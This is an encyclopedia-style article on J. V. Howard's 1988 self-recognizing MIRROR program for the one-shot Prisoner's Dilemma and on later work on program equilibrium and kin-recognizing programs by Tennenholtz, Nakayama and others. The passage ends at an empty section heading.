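# J. V. Howard's Self-Recognizing Program for the Prisoner's Dilemma (1988)

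## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for discovering the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor offers two prisoners in separate cells a lighter sentence each for confessing. Both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

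J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) presents a computer program as an answer to whether it can ever make sense to cooperate when the players meet only once. The program reads its opponent's code before it moves. It cooperates (C) if that code is identical to its own and otherwise defects (D). Howard, who worked at the London School of Economics, named this strategy MIRROR. The paper appeared in the journal *Theory and Decision* and uses the following payoffs, with Row's number first.

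| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

### The arguments for D and the argument from similarity

Howard listed three reasons to play D. First, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Switching from C to D raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3 if the opponent cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the opponent defects. Second, D is the safest move, since it guarantees at least 1, while C may give 0. Third, D dominates C, since it gives one unit more whatever the opponent does. Howard considered dominance the most powerful reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a player who reasons this way needs to know only its own payoffs, not whether the opponent is rational.

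Repeating the game a fixed number of times does not lead the players to cooperate. Both defect in the last round because no later round remains to affect. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players do not know when the series will end, because a defection may then be punished in a later round, which is impossible in a single game.

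Some authors have nonetheless argued for C in a single meeting. Anatol Rapoport tentatively made the argument in 1966, and the philosopher Lawrence Davis discussed it in 1977. It uses game theory's usual assumption that both players are completely rational, know everything about the situation, and know this about each other. Row can then reason that Column is very like Row and faces the same problem. Column will therefore reach the same conclusion as Row, just as two good students working on the same sum will get the same answer. That leaves two possible outcomes, mutual C, which gives each player 2, and mutual D, which gives each player 1, so Row should play C.

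The best-known version of the argument is in Douglas Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), a set of columns for *Scientific American*. Hofstadter thought that reasoning about the dilemma should work like arithmetic, where a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, although neither influences the other. He called players who take this into account "superrational". He then wrote to twenty friends, asking each to reply with a single C or D, which counted as a move against all nineteen others. Each pair got $3 apiece if both cooperated and $1 apiece if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would have won $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors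 $43 apiece and the cooperators $15. The result does not refute an argument about ideal reasoners, but it is a reason to be careful about the premise that players reason alike, since twenty bright people given the same instructions plainly did not.

The main objection is that Row's choice does not affect Column's, however similar the two players are, so Row should take Column's move as given and defect. The dispute is over whether Row may treat its own choice as evidence about Column's. Suppose it may, and Row believes that Column will make the same move as Row with probability *p*. With Howard's payoffs, C is then worth 2*p* and D is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, so C is better whenever *p* is above three quarters. If Row must instead treat the probability that Column cooperates as a fixed value *q*, C is worth 2*q* and D is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 1, so D is better by one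 unit for every value of *q*.

The game theorist Ken Binmore, in a review of Robert Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, called Rapoport's argument the "Symmetry Fallacy". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which built on Howard's work, was milder. It described Hofstadter's claim that similar minds are enough for cooperation as controversial, "to say the least". Philosophers have not settled the matter.

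They disagree in the same way over Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if the prediction was that the person would take that box alone. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both yields a thousand dollars more than taking one, just as D always yields one unit more than C. Yet people who take one box, like people who cooperate with a near-copy of themselves, can expect to end up richer.

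### From people to programs

Howard found the argument from similarity unusual and did not defend it as it stood. Howard set aside "the murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation" and modeled the dilemma with computer programs in place of people. Howard had used the same device in 1975 on a problem about statistical inference, and thought it often makes a philosophical puzzle clearer.

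Treating the players as programs removes two difficulties. It replaces the vague notion of similarity between minds with an exact test of whether two programs have the same text, and nobody needs to ask whether a program could have chosen otherwise. The model also needs no definition of rationality. Game theorists usually assume that each player knows the others to be rational, but this assumption is unclear until "rational" is defined. Howard thought game theory had defined it for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but had failed to do so for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard therefore assumed instead that the players know each other's algorithms.

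Replacing people with programs also changes the question somewhat. A person who intends to cooperate can still change their mind when the moment comes, while a program runs as written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits Howard with an early and enlightening discussion of this viewpoint, describes the task as designing agents that would do well in the game rather than playing it. Someone who rejects the argument from similarity for human beings can therefore accept everything Howard proved about programs.

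Programs had already competed in the Prisoner's Dilemma around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated game, which Hofstadter described in detail. The first had fourteen entries, plus one program that moved at random, and every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The second drew 62 entries from six countries, and the length of its games varied at random. Rapoport won both with TIT FOR TAT, the shortest program entered in either tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. TIT FOR TAT never outscored an opponent in a direct encounter, but it won on total points because so many of its games settled into cooperation.

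Howard regarded TIT FOR TAT as a solution to the repeated game because, in a population that consists only of TIT FOR TAT programs, no change could make both players in a game better off. The population is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of invaders using another strategy would do worse than the rest and die out. Binmore thought that Axelrod's admirers had made far too much of the tournaments. When another researcher repeated the evolutionary simulation, a mixture of strategies survived, and TIT FOR TAT made up only a little more than a sixth of it. This criticism does little to weaken Howard's project, which adopted the same standard (good payoffs for all and resistance to invaders) but needed a different strategy to meet it. TIT FOR TAT depends on what a particular opponent did last time, so it cannot work as intended in a one-shot game, where the players have no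 previous moves to respond to.

### A tournament of masked players

Howard accordingly imagined a tournament with other rules. Each player meets every other player exactly once, and no player can tell whether it has met a given opponent before. Before each game, each player receives its opponent's complete program as data. It can therefore recognize types but not individuals, where a type consists of all players that run the same program. The organizers enter several copies of every program, since otherwise no program would meet another of its own type.

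Authors may let their players keep records of earlier games against the various types. Howard counted any stored data as part of the program, however, so a player changes its own type when it records something. Without this rule, two players with the same instructions but different memories would count as the same type even though they might behave differently, and an opponent that treated them alike could badly mispredict one of them.

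One of Axelrod's entrants, J. Graaskamp, had already submitted a program that tried to recognize its twin, and it did so by watching how the other program played the first 56 moves. Recognition of that kind is impossible in a single game, in which the only move comes too late to be of use. Reading the opponent's code gets round this. Howard credited the idea to Binmore, in *Modeling Rational Players*, a colleague at the London School of Economics who treated rational players as computing machines. Binmore had suggested studying games between players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a numerical code for a program, from which anyone who knows the coding scheme can recover the full text. (Binmore himself thought that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma remained irrational under these conditions.)

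The picture of the forehead also fits because people cannot see their own foreheads. *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Mikio Nakayama's later and more formal treatment of Howard's set-up, states that every program receives its opponent's number but not its own. A program therefore cannot recognize its own type simply by comparing two inputs.

### Why simulation runs into a regress

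Howard began with the obvious approach, which is to run the opponent's program. Program A reads program B, simulates what B will do when it receives A as data, and picks the best reply. If B plays D without reading its data, the simulation ends at once.

The plan fails when B follows it too. To find B's move, A runs B on the text of A. The simulated B then runs A on the text of B to find A's move. That simulated A starts another simulation of B, and so on without end. No simulation ever returns an answer, so both programs run forever.

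Even with unlimited time, there may be no pair of moves that satisfies both players' rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one player whose rule is to copy the other's move and a second player whose rule is to do the opposite. If both players copy instead, mutual C and mutual D each satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which to play.

Nigel Howard, a different author from J. V. Howard, had found a way round this kind of circle in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), the work that Rapoport later came to favour as a resolution of the dilemma. In a metagame, one player chooses, in place of a move, a rule that fixes a move for each choice the other player might make. Nigel Howard stacked such games in levels. At the first level, Column chooses among four rules: always C, always D, copy Row, or do the opposite of Row. One level up, Row chooses a rule that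 responds to Column's rule. Suppose Column copies, and Row cooperates if and only if Column's rule is to copy. Both then cooperate and get 2. If Column switches to always D, Row defects too and Column gets 1. If Column switches to either of the other rules, it cooperates while Row defects, and gets 0. Row would also drop to 1 by defecting against a copier. Mutual cooperation is thus an equilibrium at this level, and no circle arises, because Row's rule refers to Column's rule, while Column's refers only to Row's final move. But the theorist supplies the levels, and the theory does not specify which level two actual players are on or which of them should copy.

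J. V. Howard's tournament has no levels, so any program can meet any other, including its own copy, and two programs could try to simulate each other without end. Howard therefore required every program to produce its move within a specified time or number of steps. This limit guarantees that each game ends, but it does not allow both programs to complete their simulations. If A runs B's whole computation step by step before choosing its move, A takes more steps than B. If B does the same with A, B must also take more steps than A, which is impossible. At least one of them has to stop simulating and use a move that its author fixed in advance.

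By the dominance argument, D yields one unit more than C against an opponent whose move is fixed. Forecasting that move therefore looks unnecessary, as Howard remarked, and an author might as well submit a program that always plays D. But the authors in this tournament are choosing programs, and an opponent's move may depend on the text it reads.

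## Howard's program that recognizes its own text

MIRROR compares the text of its opponent's program with its own, without running that program or predicting its move. This avoids the infinite regress that occurs when two programs try to simulate each other. Howard still had to show that a program can make this comparison when its only input is its opponent's text.

### A text that stores half of itself

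The obvious method, storing a complete copy of the program inside itself, fails because the copy would have to contain another copy, which would have to contain another, and the text would never end.

Howard first gave the solution as an algorithm in plain English. Call its instructions T. The whole algorithm consists of T followed by T again in quotation marks. T tells the reader to do this with any proposed algorithm:

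1. Check that its first part is the text in quotation marks at the end of these instructions.
2. Check that the rest of it is a copy of that first part in quotation marks.
3. If it passes both checks, declare it the same algorithm. Otherwise declare it a different one.

The first check confirms that the proposed algorithm begins with T, and the second that it continues with T in quotation marks and then ends. Only the algorithm's own text passes both checks. The algorithm is finite because it stores only T and uses it twice, once without quotation marks and once with them. If T had 500 characters, the whole algorithm would have 1,002.

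Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which he proved in 1938, guarantees that such programs exist. For any computable rule *h* that assigns a result to a pair of program texts, some program *e* gives the result *h*(*e*, *y*) for every text *y* that it receives. An author can therefore write a program as if it had access to its own text, and some real program will behave that way. For MIRROR, let *h*(*x*, *y*) be C if *x* and *y* are identical and D if they differ. The program *e* then plays C against a copy of itself and D against everything else. Nakayama used this method in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* to prove that a self-recognizing player exists, whereas Howard had constructed one directly.

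Quines, which are programs that print their own text, use the same trick. Later authors often skip the construction. For example, Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives each program access to its own code and points out that the same results hold without this assumption.

The restriction to programs matters because, as Wärneryd (2009) showed in *Observable Strategies*, no game can both let players observe each other's strategies perfectly and allow every logically possible strategy. For any set of strategies, one can define another that plays against each member the opposite of what that member plays against itself. This new strategy differs from every member in at least one case, so it is not in the set. Howard's tournament avoids the contradiction because it admits only programs that finish in time. A program that tried to follow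 Wärneryd's rule by simulation would fall into the regress when it played a copy of itself.

### The BASIC program

Howard's appendix implements the same plan in 37 lines of BASIC, numbered in tens. Lines 10 to 180 are the instructions. Lines 190 to 360 repeat those eighteen lines in order, each preceded by the word DATA. This word marks the line as stored text, as the quotation marks do in the English version. Line 370 is END.

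The program goes through its stored lines twice. At each step it reads one line of the opponent's program and one stored line. It puts a line number and a short insertion in front of the stored line, then compares the result with the opponent's line. The insertion is a single space in the first pass and the word DATA, with a space on each side, in the second. Each pass begins with the same stored line:

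| | Line number | Stored line | What the opponent's line must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pass** | 10 | `linenum = 0` | `10 linenum = 0` |
| **Second pass** | 190 | `linenum = 0` | `190 DATA linenum = 0` |

If the lines match, the program goes on to the next pair. If they differ, even by one character, it prints "Different Program" and stops. The first pass ends at the stored line that consists only of the word STOP, which is the eighteenth, so by then the program has checked the opponent's lines 10 to 180. The instruction RESTORE then takes the program back to the first stored line, while the line counter carries on from 180, so the second pass checks lines 190 to 360 against the same eighteen stored lines. Finally, the program checks line 370 and prints "Same Program" if it is END. The program never makes more than 37 comparisons, however long the opponent's program is, so a time limit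 is easy to meet.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) observe in *Program equilibrium* that this program only prints a verdict. To turn it into a player, a programmer would have to change lines 100 and 160, which print "Different Program", so that they play D, and line 170, which prints "Same Program", so that it plays C. The stored copies of those lines, at 280, 340 and 350, need the same changes. Otherwise the program would still compare its opponents with the old text and would defect against copies of itself.

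### What MIRROR wins

Howard's example is a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always play D. A MIRROR scores 2 against each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13. A defector scores 1 against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9.

With *m* MIRRORs and *n* defectors, each MIRROR scores 2(*m* − 1) + *n* and each defector scores *m* + *n* − 1. The difference is *m* − 1, regardless of the number of defectors. A single MIRROR ties with the defectors because it has no copy to cooperate with, but two or more MIRRORs each score higher than the defectors.

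Adding programs that play the same move against everyone would not change MIRROR's lead over the unconditional defectors, because both play D against such programs and get the same points. Opponents that read code can change the lead, because they can treat the two differently. Suppose that three more programs enter Howard's tournament, and that each plays C against the unconditional defectors and D against MIRROR. A defector gains 3 from each of them and finishes with 18, while a MIRROR gains 1 from each and finishes with 16. An author would have little reason to submit such a program, but the rules allow it. A larger rival group of self-recognizing programs can also beat MIRROR. Howard accepted that there may be no best program for all populations of opponents.

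In any population, no opponent can defect while MIRROR cooperates, because MIRROR plays C only against a program with its own text, and that program also plays C. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. They call MIRROR "CliqueBot" because it cooperates only with the "clique" of its own copies.

Howard makes a stronger claim about a population in which everyone uses MIRROR. Every game there ends in mutual cooperation, and each player scores 2. MIRROR defects against any other program, so an invader using one scores 1 against MIRROR if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. Invaders may score higher against each other, but they seldom meet while they are few.

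The argument holds as long as the invaders make up less than half of a large population whose members are paired at random. Let *s* be the invaders' share. An invader gets at most 1 from a MIRROR, and two invaders who meet average at most 2 each, since the largest total in the payoff table is 4. The invaders therefore average at most 1 × (1 − *s*) + 2*s*, or 1 + *s*. A MIRROR gets 2 from other MIRRORs and at least 1 from an invader, so it averages at least 2 − *s*, which is greater than 1 + *s* when *s* is less than one half.

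A few MIRRORs can invade a population of unconditional defectors, because they earn 1 against each defector, as the defectors do against one another, and 2 whenever they meet a copy of themselves. Nakayama found that when the available strategies are C, D and self-recognition, only self-recognition is evolutionarily stable, although mutual defection remains a Nash equilibrium.

Howard concluded that the one-shot dilemma has a solution in the same sense that TIT FOR TAT solves the repeated game, and that this solution closely resembles Rapoport's argument from similarity. The conclusion holds for a population in which everyone already uses the same program text. It does not explain how separate authors would come to submit the same text, although they could copy a published listing such as Howard's.

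### One extra space

Howard pointed out that two copies of the program cooperate only if their text is identical. Adding an extra space to one line, and making the same change in the corresponding DATA line, produces another program that recognizes itself. The two versions follow the same strategy, but neither recognizes the other, so both defect. Howard remarked that cooperation within groups but not between them, even when the groups barely differ, is "scarcely unknown in the real world".

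Players' average payoff falls quickly as the number of versions grows. If a large population contains *k* types in equal numbers, a player meets its own type with probability 1/*k* and gets 2, and otherwise gets 1. Its average is 2/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) = 1 + 1/*k*. This is 2 with one type, 1.5 with two and 1.1 with ten, hardly more than the 1 that unconditional defectors earn among themselves. MIRROR's stability makes the problem worse, because a type that already holds the majority will drive out a slightly different version just as it drives out a defector.

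Howard considered it a genuine problem to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation, and he offered no general solution. Barasz and colleagues discuss one workaround, which is to store a list of acceptable programs. The programmer must then make sure that every program on the list would cooperate in return, and the list doesn't help with programs the programmer did not foresee. Another idea is to compare the programs' behavior instead of their text, but van der Hoek and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically.

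### Copies, relatives and green beards

A different objection is that two players with the same program are really one individual, so they are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. Howard replied that a more sophisticated program could compare only the subroutine its opponent uses to play this game with its own, and cooperate if the two were identical. Two such programs might differ in everything else, and could even keep different records of earlier games, as long as the subroutine did not consult them. Howard compared them to individuals that share a gene for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and thought they must count as separate individuals, as human twins do.

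This answers the objection well, but a program could contain the right subroutine as a decoy and use another one to choose its move. The organizers could prevent this by requiring every author to put the subroutine in a marked place and running only the code there. Without such a rule, a program would have to work out which part of its opponent's code determines the move, which is much harder than comparing two texts. Subroutine matching also does not solve the extra-space problem, since an extra space inside the subroutine still creates a new type.

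Howard also rejected the idea that MIRROR merely illustrates the familiar biological fact that relatives help each other. Relatives share genes, and the success of a shared gene depends on the sum of both players' payoffs. With Howard's numbers, mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each player, a game in which only one defects is worth 3, and mutual defection is worth 2. C is always better than D by one unit in that game, so there is no dilemma. Two MIRRORs keep the original payoffs, so each would gain from defecting if the other's move stayed the same.

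Howard also proposed a pair of programs, P and Q, that recognize each other but not themselves. They cooperate with each other but defect against their own copies, so shared ancestry cannot explain their cooperation. Howard saw them as a model of symbiosis. A small change to the English algorithm produces such a pair. Let A be the instructions of P and B those of Q, and let each program store both texts in quotation marks after its own instructions. P then checks that its opponent consists of B followed by the two quoted texts, while Q checks for A followed by the same two.

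The nearest idea in biology is the "green-beard effect". William Hamilton suggested in 1964 that a single gene might both give its carriers a visible label and make them help others with that label, and Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example. The weakness is that a mutant can grow the beard without helping anyone. Wärneryd makes the same objection to the idea that evolution would give honest cooperators a visible mark, since defectors with the mark would do better than the cooperators. MIRROR does not have this weakness because its label is its own text, which corresponds to the gene. A mutant that behaves differently must have a different text, and so loses the label.

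Howard doubted that green beards exist in nature, but biologists have since found some. In 1998 Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported that fire ant workers with a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. The workers identify these queens by smell, not by reading the gene, so the finding does not support a possibility Howard thought even less likely, that animals recognize sections of genetic code directly.

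### Faster programs and the hierarchy

MIRROR doesn't forecast its opponent's move, but Howard also considered programs that could. Suppose every program has the same fixed time to compute its move, but some run on fast computers and others on slow ones. A fast program then has time to simulate a slow program's whole computation and find out what it will play. In a strategy Howard called TAT-FOR-TAT, the fast program forecasts the slow program's move and plays the same move.

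A slow program that meets TAT-FOR-TAT gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate. The dominance argument fails here because the opponent copies the slow program's move. The slow program is in the same position as the chooser in Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor's method is known, since it runs the chooser's code.

The fast program could score 3 by forecasting C and then playing D. Copying is better only because the slow program's author can read the fast program's listing and would make the slow program defect against a program that did this.

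Howard described how such an author would write a slow program that stores the fast program's listing. The slow program first checks whether its opponent is the fast program and, if not, whether the opponent is a copy of the slow program. It cooperates in either case and defects against everyone else. If several authors follow this plan separately, their slow programs will cooperate with the fast program but not with those of the other authors. The fast programs get cooperation from everyone if they also recognize their own copies.

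With two fast programs and three slow types of four copies each, a fast program scores 2 against each of its thirteen opponents, for a total of 26. A slow program scores 2 against each of the two fast programs and the three other copies of itself, and 1 against each of the eight remaining programs, for a total of 18. The fast programs win without outscoring any opponent in a direct meeting, as TIT FOR TAT did in Axelrod's tournaments.

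Computers that were faster still could forecast the moves of the fast ones. Howard also gave a version that does not depend on the machine's speed. The organizers drop the time limit and require only that every program eventually stops. A program may then simulate its opponent for *N* steps. If the opponent finishes within that limit, the program copies the opponent's move, and otherwise it plays D. Programs with larger values of *N* can forecast the moves of those with smaller values, so the programs form a hierarchy.

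The hierarchy has no top, because any program that always stops can be predicted by another that simulates it to the end. The first program cannot predict the second this way, since two programs cannot both complete simulations of each other. Howard concluded that there would be "no godlike program superior to all others".

A higher place in the hierarchy does not by itself bring cooperation. When two of these *N*-step programs with different limits meet, the one with the smaller limit runs out of steps and plays D. The other either forecasts this D and copies it or also runs out of steps, so both defect. Two identical copies also run out of steps and defect. Cooperation requires the lower program to recognize the higher one's listing, as Howard's slow program does, or the two to recognize each other as copies. FairBot, a later program, uses proof instead of simulation and cooperates if it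 can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

### McAfee's earlier result

R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario found a self-recognizing program for the Prisoner's Dilemma before Howard did. In a note added just before his paper went to press, Howard reported that McAfee had independently established the result and its application to the game. McAfee's article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, dates from 1984 but was still unpublished when Howard added the note.

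Later authors have divided the credit differently. Van der Hoek and colleagues attribute the idea of program equilibrium to Howard alone. Oesterheld credits McAfee and Howard with first showing that access to source code makes mutual cooperation possible. He adds that McAfee had already discussed quines in this setting, and cites a copy of the article on McAfee's website. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) also traces the program to both, and identifies the same program in a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein and a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz.

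## Program equilibrium and kin recognition

MIRROR plays only one game and cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz extended the comparison of texts to other games, with any number of players. Mikio Nakayama, an economist at Keio University in Tokyo, extended the comparison to programs that are not exact copies.

### Tennenholtz's program game

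Tennenholtz, of the Technion in Haifa, started from a point John von Neumann made in a 1945 report on an early computer, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Tennenholtz had the internet in mind, where software agents already placed bids for people in eBay auctions. In one example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Each would most like to keep their own space private while the other opens theirs, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

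In the program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. A computer runs all the programs, and each program can refer to the text of the others. The programming language has no loops, so every program stops. A program's output is a mixed strategy, which gives the probability of each move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs, one for each player, where no player can get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program.

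For the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players submit this program:

`IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1); STOP;`

P1 and P2 are the texts that players 1 and 2 submitted. DO(1,0) plays C with probability 1, and DO(0,1) plays D with probability 1. Unlike Howard's, the program doesn't need a stored copy of itself, because the language gives it access to both texts.

Both players submitting this program is an equilibrium. If they do, the texts match, both programs play C, and each player gets 2 with Howard's payoffs. If player 1 switches to any other program, the texts differ, so player 2's program plays D and player 1 gets at most 1. Player 1 therefore does worse by switching, and the same holds for player 2.

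Two programs that always play D are also a program equilibrium, since a player who switches to another program still faces D and gets at most 1.

### Punishment within a single game

In an infinitely repeated game, players can sustain many outcomes by using later rounds to punish anyone who deviates. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Tennenholtz proved one for games played only once.

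The theorem uses each player's threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to with mixed strategies if the player makes the best reply. In Howard's game it is 1 for both players. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row's best reply is D, which gives an expected payoff of 1 + 2*q*. Column can reduce this to 1 by never cooperating.

Now take any combination of independent mixed strategies that gives every player at least the threat point. Tennenholtz showed that some program equilibrium makes the players use exactly these strategies. All of them submit the same text, which lists the agreed strategy for each player and the strategies that would hold each player to the threat point. The program then does the following:

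1. It compares every other player's program with its own text.
2. If it finds one that differs, it plays its own part in punishing that player.
3. If all of them match, it plays its own agreed strategy.

The program also knows the number of the player it is playing for, so identical texts can give different players different moves.

Suppose the text tells Row always to cooperate and Column to cooperate three times in four, and tells both to play D against any other program. Row gets ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5, and Column gets ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2.25. A player who submits anything else faces D and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Row would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, but cannot get it by changing only its own program.

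Column could demand even more. If Column cooperates only half the time, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2.5. Column can't demand more than that, because Row can always secure 1 by submitting a program that plays D against everyone. There are infinitely many program equilibria, and the players disagree about which is best. Players who want to cooperate must agree on how to divide the gains as well as on a common program text.

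The word "independent" in the theorem makes no difference in Howard's game, where independent strategies can produce any average of the four outcomes. It matters in the Battle of the Sexes. In Wärneryd's version, both players get nothing if they choose the same move. If they choose different moves, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, and who gets 2 depends on who chose which move. A shared coin toss between the two good outcomes would give each player 1.5 on average. Independent strategies cannot achieve this, because players who randomize separately sometimes choose the same move.

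Tennenholtz left the mixing of programs for later study. Wärneryd found a way for players to toss a shared coin when they can see something about each other's strategies. Each player picks one of two visible labels at random. If the labels match, they play one of the two good outcomes, and otherwise they play the other. Neither player can change the odds, because the other player's label is equally likely to be either one. A player who shows neither label gets a payoff of at most 1.

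### Who cited Howard

Rubinstein's 1998 book treated the choice of a program as a game before Tennenholtz did. In the book, two copies of the self-recognizing machine form an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rubinstein credited Howard with the machine and stated a similar result for other two-player games, using a single fixed move as punishment. Tennenholtz's theorem also covers mixed strategies and games with more than two players.

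Tennenholtz's reference list includes neither Rubinstein's book nor J. V. Howard's paper. The text mentions conditional moves, "as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson", and a footnote refers readers to the section on transparency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the 2003 edition, that section discusses Nigel Howard's metagames but does not mention J. V. Howard, who appears in a later edition. Tennenholtz therefore probably meant Nigel Howard, and the paper contains no evidence that he knew of J. V. Howard's program.

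Peter Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* (1992) also replaced people with programs that can read and run each other. Danielson favored "reciprocal cooperation", in which a program cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. Such a program exploits unconditional cooperators. Danielson built an approximation of it that cooperates with its own copies.

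Other authors did cite Howard. Nakayama set out in December 1999 to generalize Howard's program, and according to a later version of that work, Tennenholtz's program has essentially the same ability as Howard's. Wärneryd cited both Howards in 2009. Van der Hoek and colleagues credited Tennenholtz with program equilibrium in an earlier conference version of their article, but credited Howard in the article itself.

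### Whether this solves the dilemma

The dominance argument still holds for moves but not for programs, because the opponent's move may depend on which program a player submits.

Binmore nonetheless rejected cooperation as irrational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among critics who think people pose the problem wrongly. In their view, the question of how rational players can achieve mutual cooperation in a true Prisoner's Dilemma has no answer, because mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of that game. Someone who holds this view can accept Tennenholtz's theorem in full, since it concerns a different game, in which the players choose programs and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

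Steven Kuhn, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, distinguishes playing the game from designing agents for it because a person's conditional strategy is only an intention. Kuhn asks why the other player should expect the person to carry it out "if there is benefit in ignoring it". He describes an agent's strategy, by contrast, as "a deterministic algorithm defining a kind of player". Kuhn suggests that agents whose intentions are visible may do better if they can commit themselves irrevocably.

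Commitment matters as much as the ability to read code. Tennenholtz assumes that the players make the moves their programs select, but does not require the computer to enforce them. If Row could ignore the program's output after both programs had selected C, Row would get 3 by playing D, and Column could reason the same way. Program equilibrium therefore solves the problem for people who can irrevocably hand the decision to a program and let others inspect it, but it gives two prisoners in separate cells no new reason to stay silent.

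### The objection to complete transparency

A more basic objection rests on a 2009 proof by the economist Wärneryd that no game can both make strategies perfectly observable and include every possible strategy. He had already raised the problem in *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* (1997).

Wärneryd's example comes from the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1986 that rational people would become "constrained maximizers". They cooperate with one another, defect against "straightforward maximizers", who always defect, and let others see which kind they are. But once these two dispositions are visible, people could also cooperate with both kinds, or only with straightforward maximizers. The original two dispositions do not specify what to do against these new ones, so the list has to grow again. It can never be complete, because there are 2ⁿ ways to answer *n* strategies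 with cooperation or defection, and 2ⁿ is always greater than *n*.

Wärneryd noted that Binmore and Rubinstein had seen this problem earlier, and accepted that Tennenholtz's game, like Howard's tournament, avoids it by admitting only programs. Every program is a finite text, so one can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The possible ways of answering every program with C or D cannot all be numbered like this, so most of them correspond to no program, and the program game leaves them out. The objection is serious for Gauthier, who did not say which dispositions people can have, but it does not affect Tennenholtz's theorems.

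Wärneryd's solution was to let players see only the class to which a strategy belongs. Suppose that class A contains two strategies. One always cooperates, and the other cooperates with members of class A and defects against members of class B. All other strategies are in class B. If both players use the conditional strategy, both get 2, and a player who switches to class B faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. The conditional strategy cannot distinguish its own copies from unconditional cooperators, but this is unnecessary because both cooperate with it.

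### Programs that recognize their kin

Nakayama looked for a program that could cooperate with more than its exact copies. Ideally, it would cooperate with every program that gives the same answer as it does to every opponent. Rice's theorem rules this out. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

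To see why, suppose a test could always determine whether a program behaves like MIRROR. Take any program P and write a program Q that runs P and then, if P stops, acts as MIRROR would. Q behaves like MIRROR only if P stops. The test would therefore show whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Nakayama therefore defined a narrower relation that a program can check from the text. The definition uses a few chosen instructions that have no effect, such as REM in BASIC, which marks a remark that the computer ignores. A program's descendants are all the programs made by adding any number of these instructions to its end, in any order. Two programs are kin if they have a common ancestor, and every program counts as its own ancestor. To test for kinship, a program would remove these instructions from the end of both texts and compare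 what is left.

Nakayama's later version allows other definitions of descent if they meet three conditions. An algorithm must be able to decide whether one program descends from another. A descendant's code number must never be lower than its ancestor's, so that a search for a common ancestor has to check only finitely many numbers. Two sets of descendants may overlap only if one contains the other. This third condition ensures that if *x* is kin to *y* and *y* is kin to *z*, then *x* is kin to *z*.

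The recursion theorem turns the test for kinship into a kin-recognizing program, just as it turns a test for identical texts into MIRROR. The program plays C against kin and D against any other opponent. Its descendants do the same and have the same kin, so any two members of the family cooperate. For example, a version with ten remarks at the end cooperates with a version that has none, whereas two versions of MIRROR that differed in this way would both defect. This solves the extra-space problem only for changes that the definition of kinship covers.

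Like MIRROR, the family as a whole is evolutionarily stable because its members defect against outsiders. Different members do equally well against one another, so the mix within the family can change without reducing cooperation.

### The program that sacrifices itself

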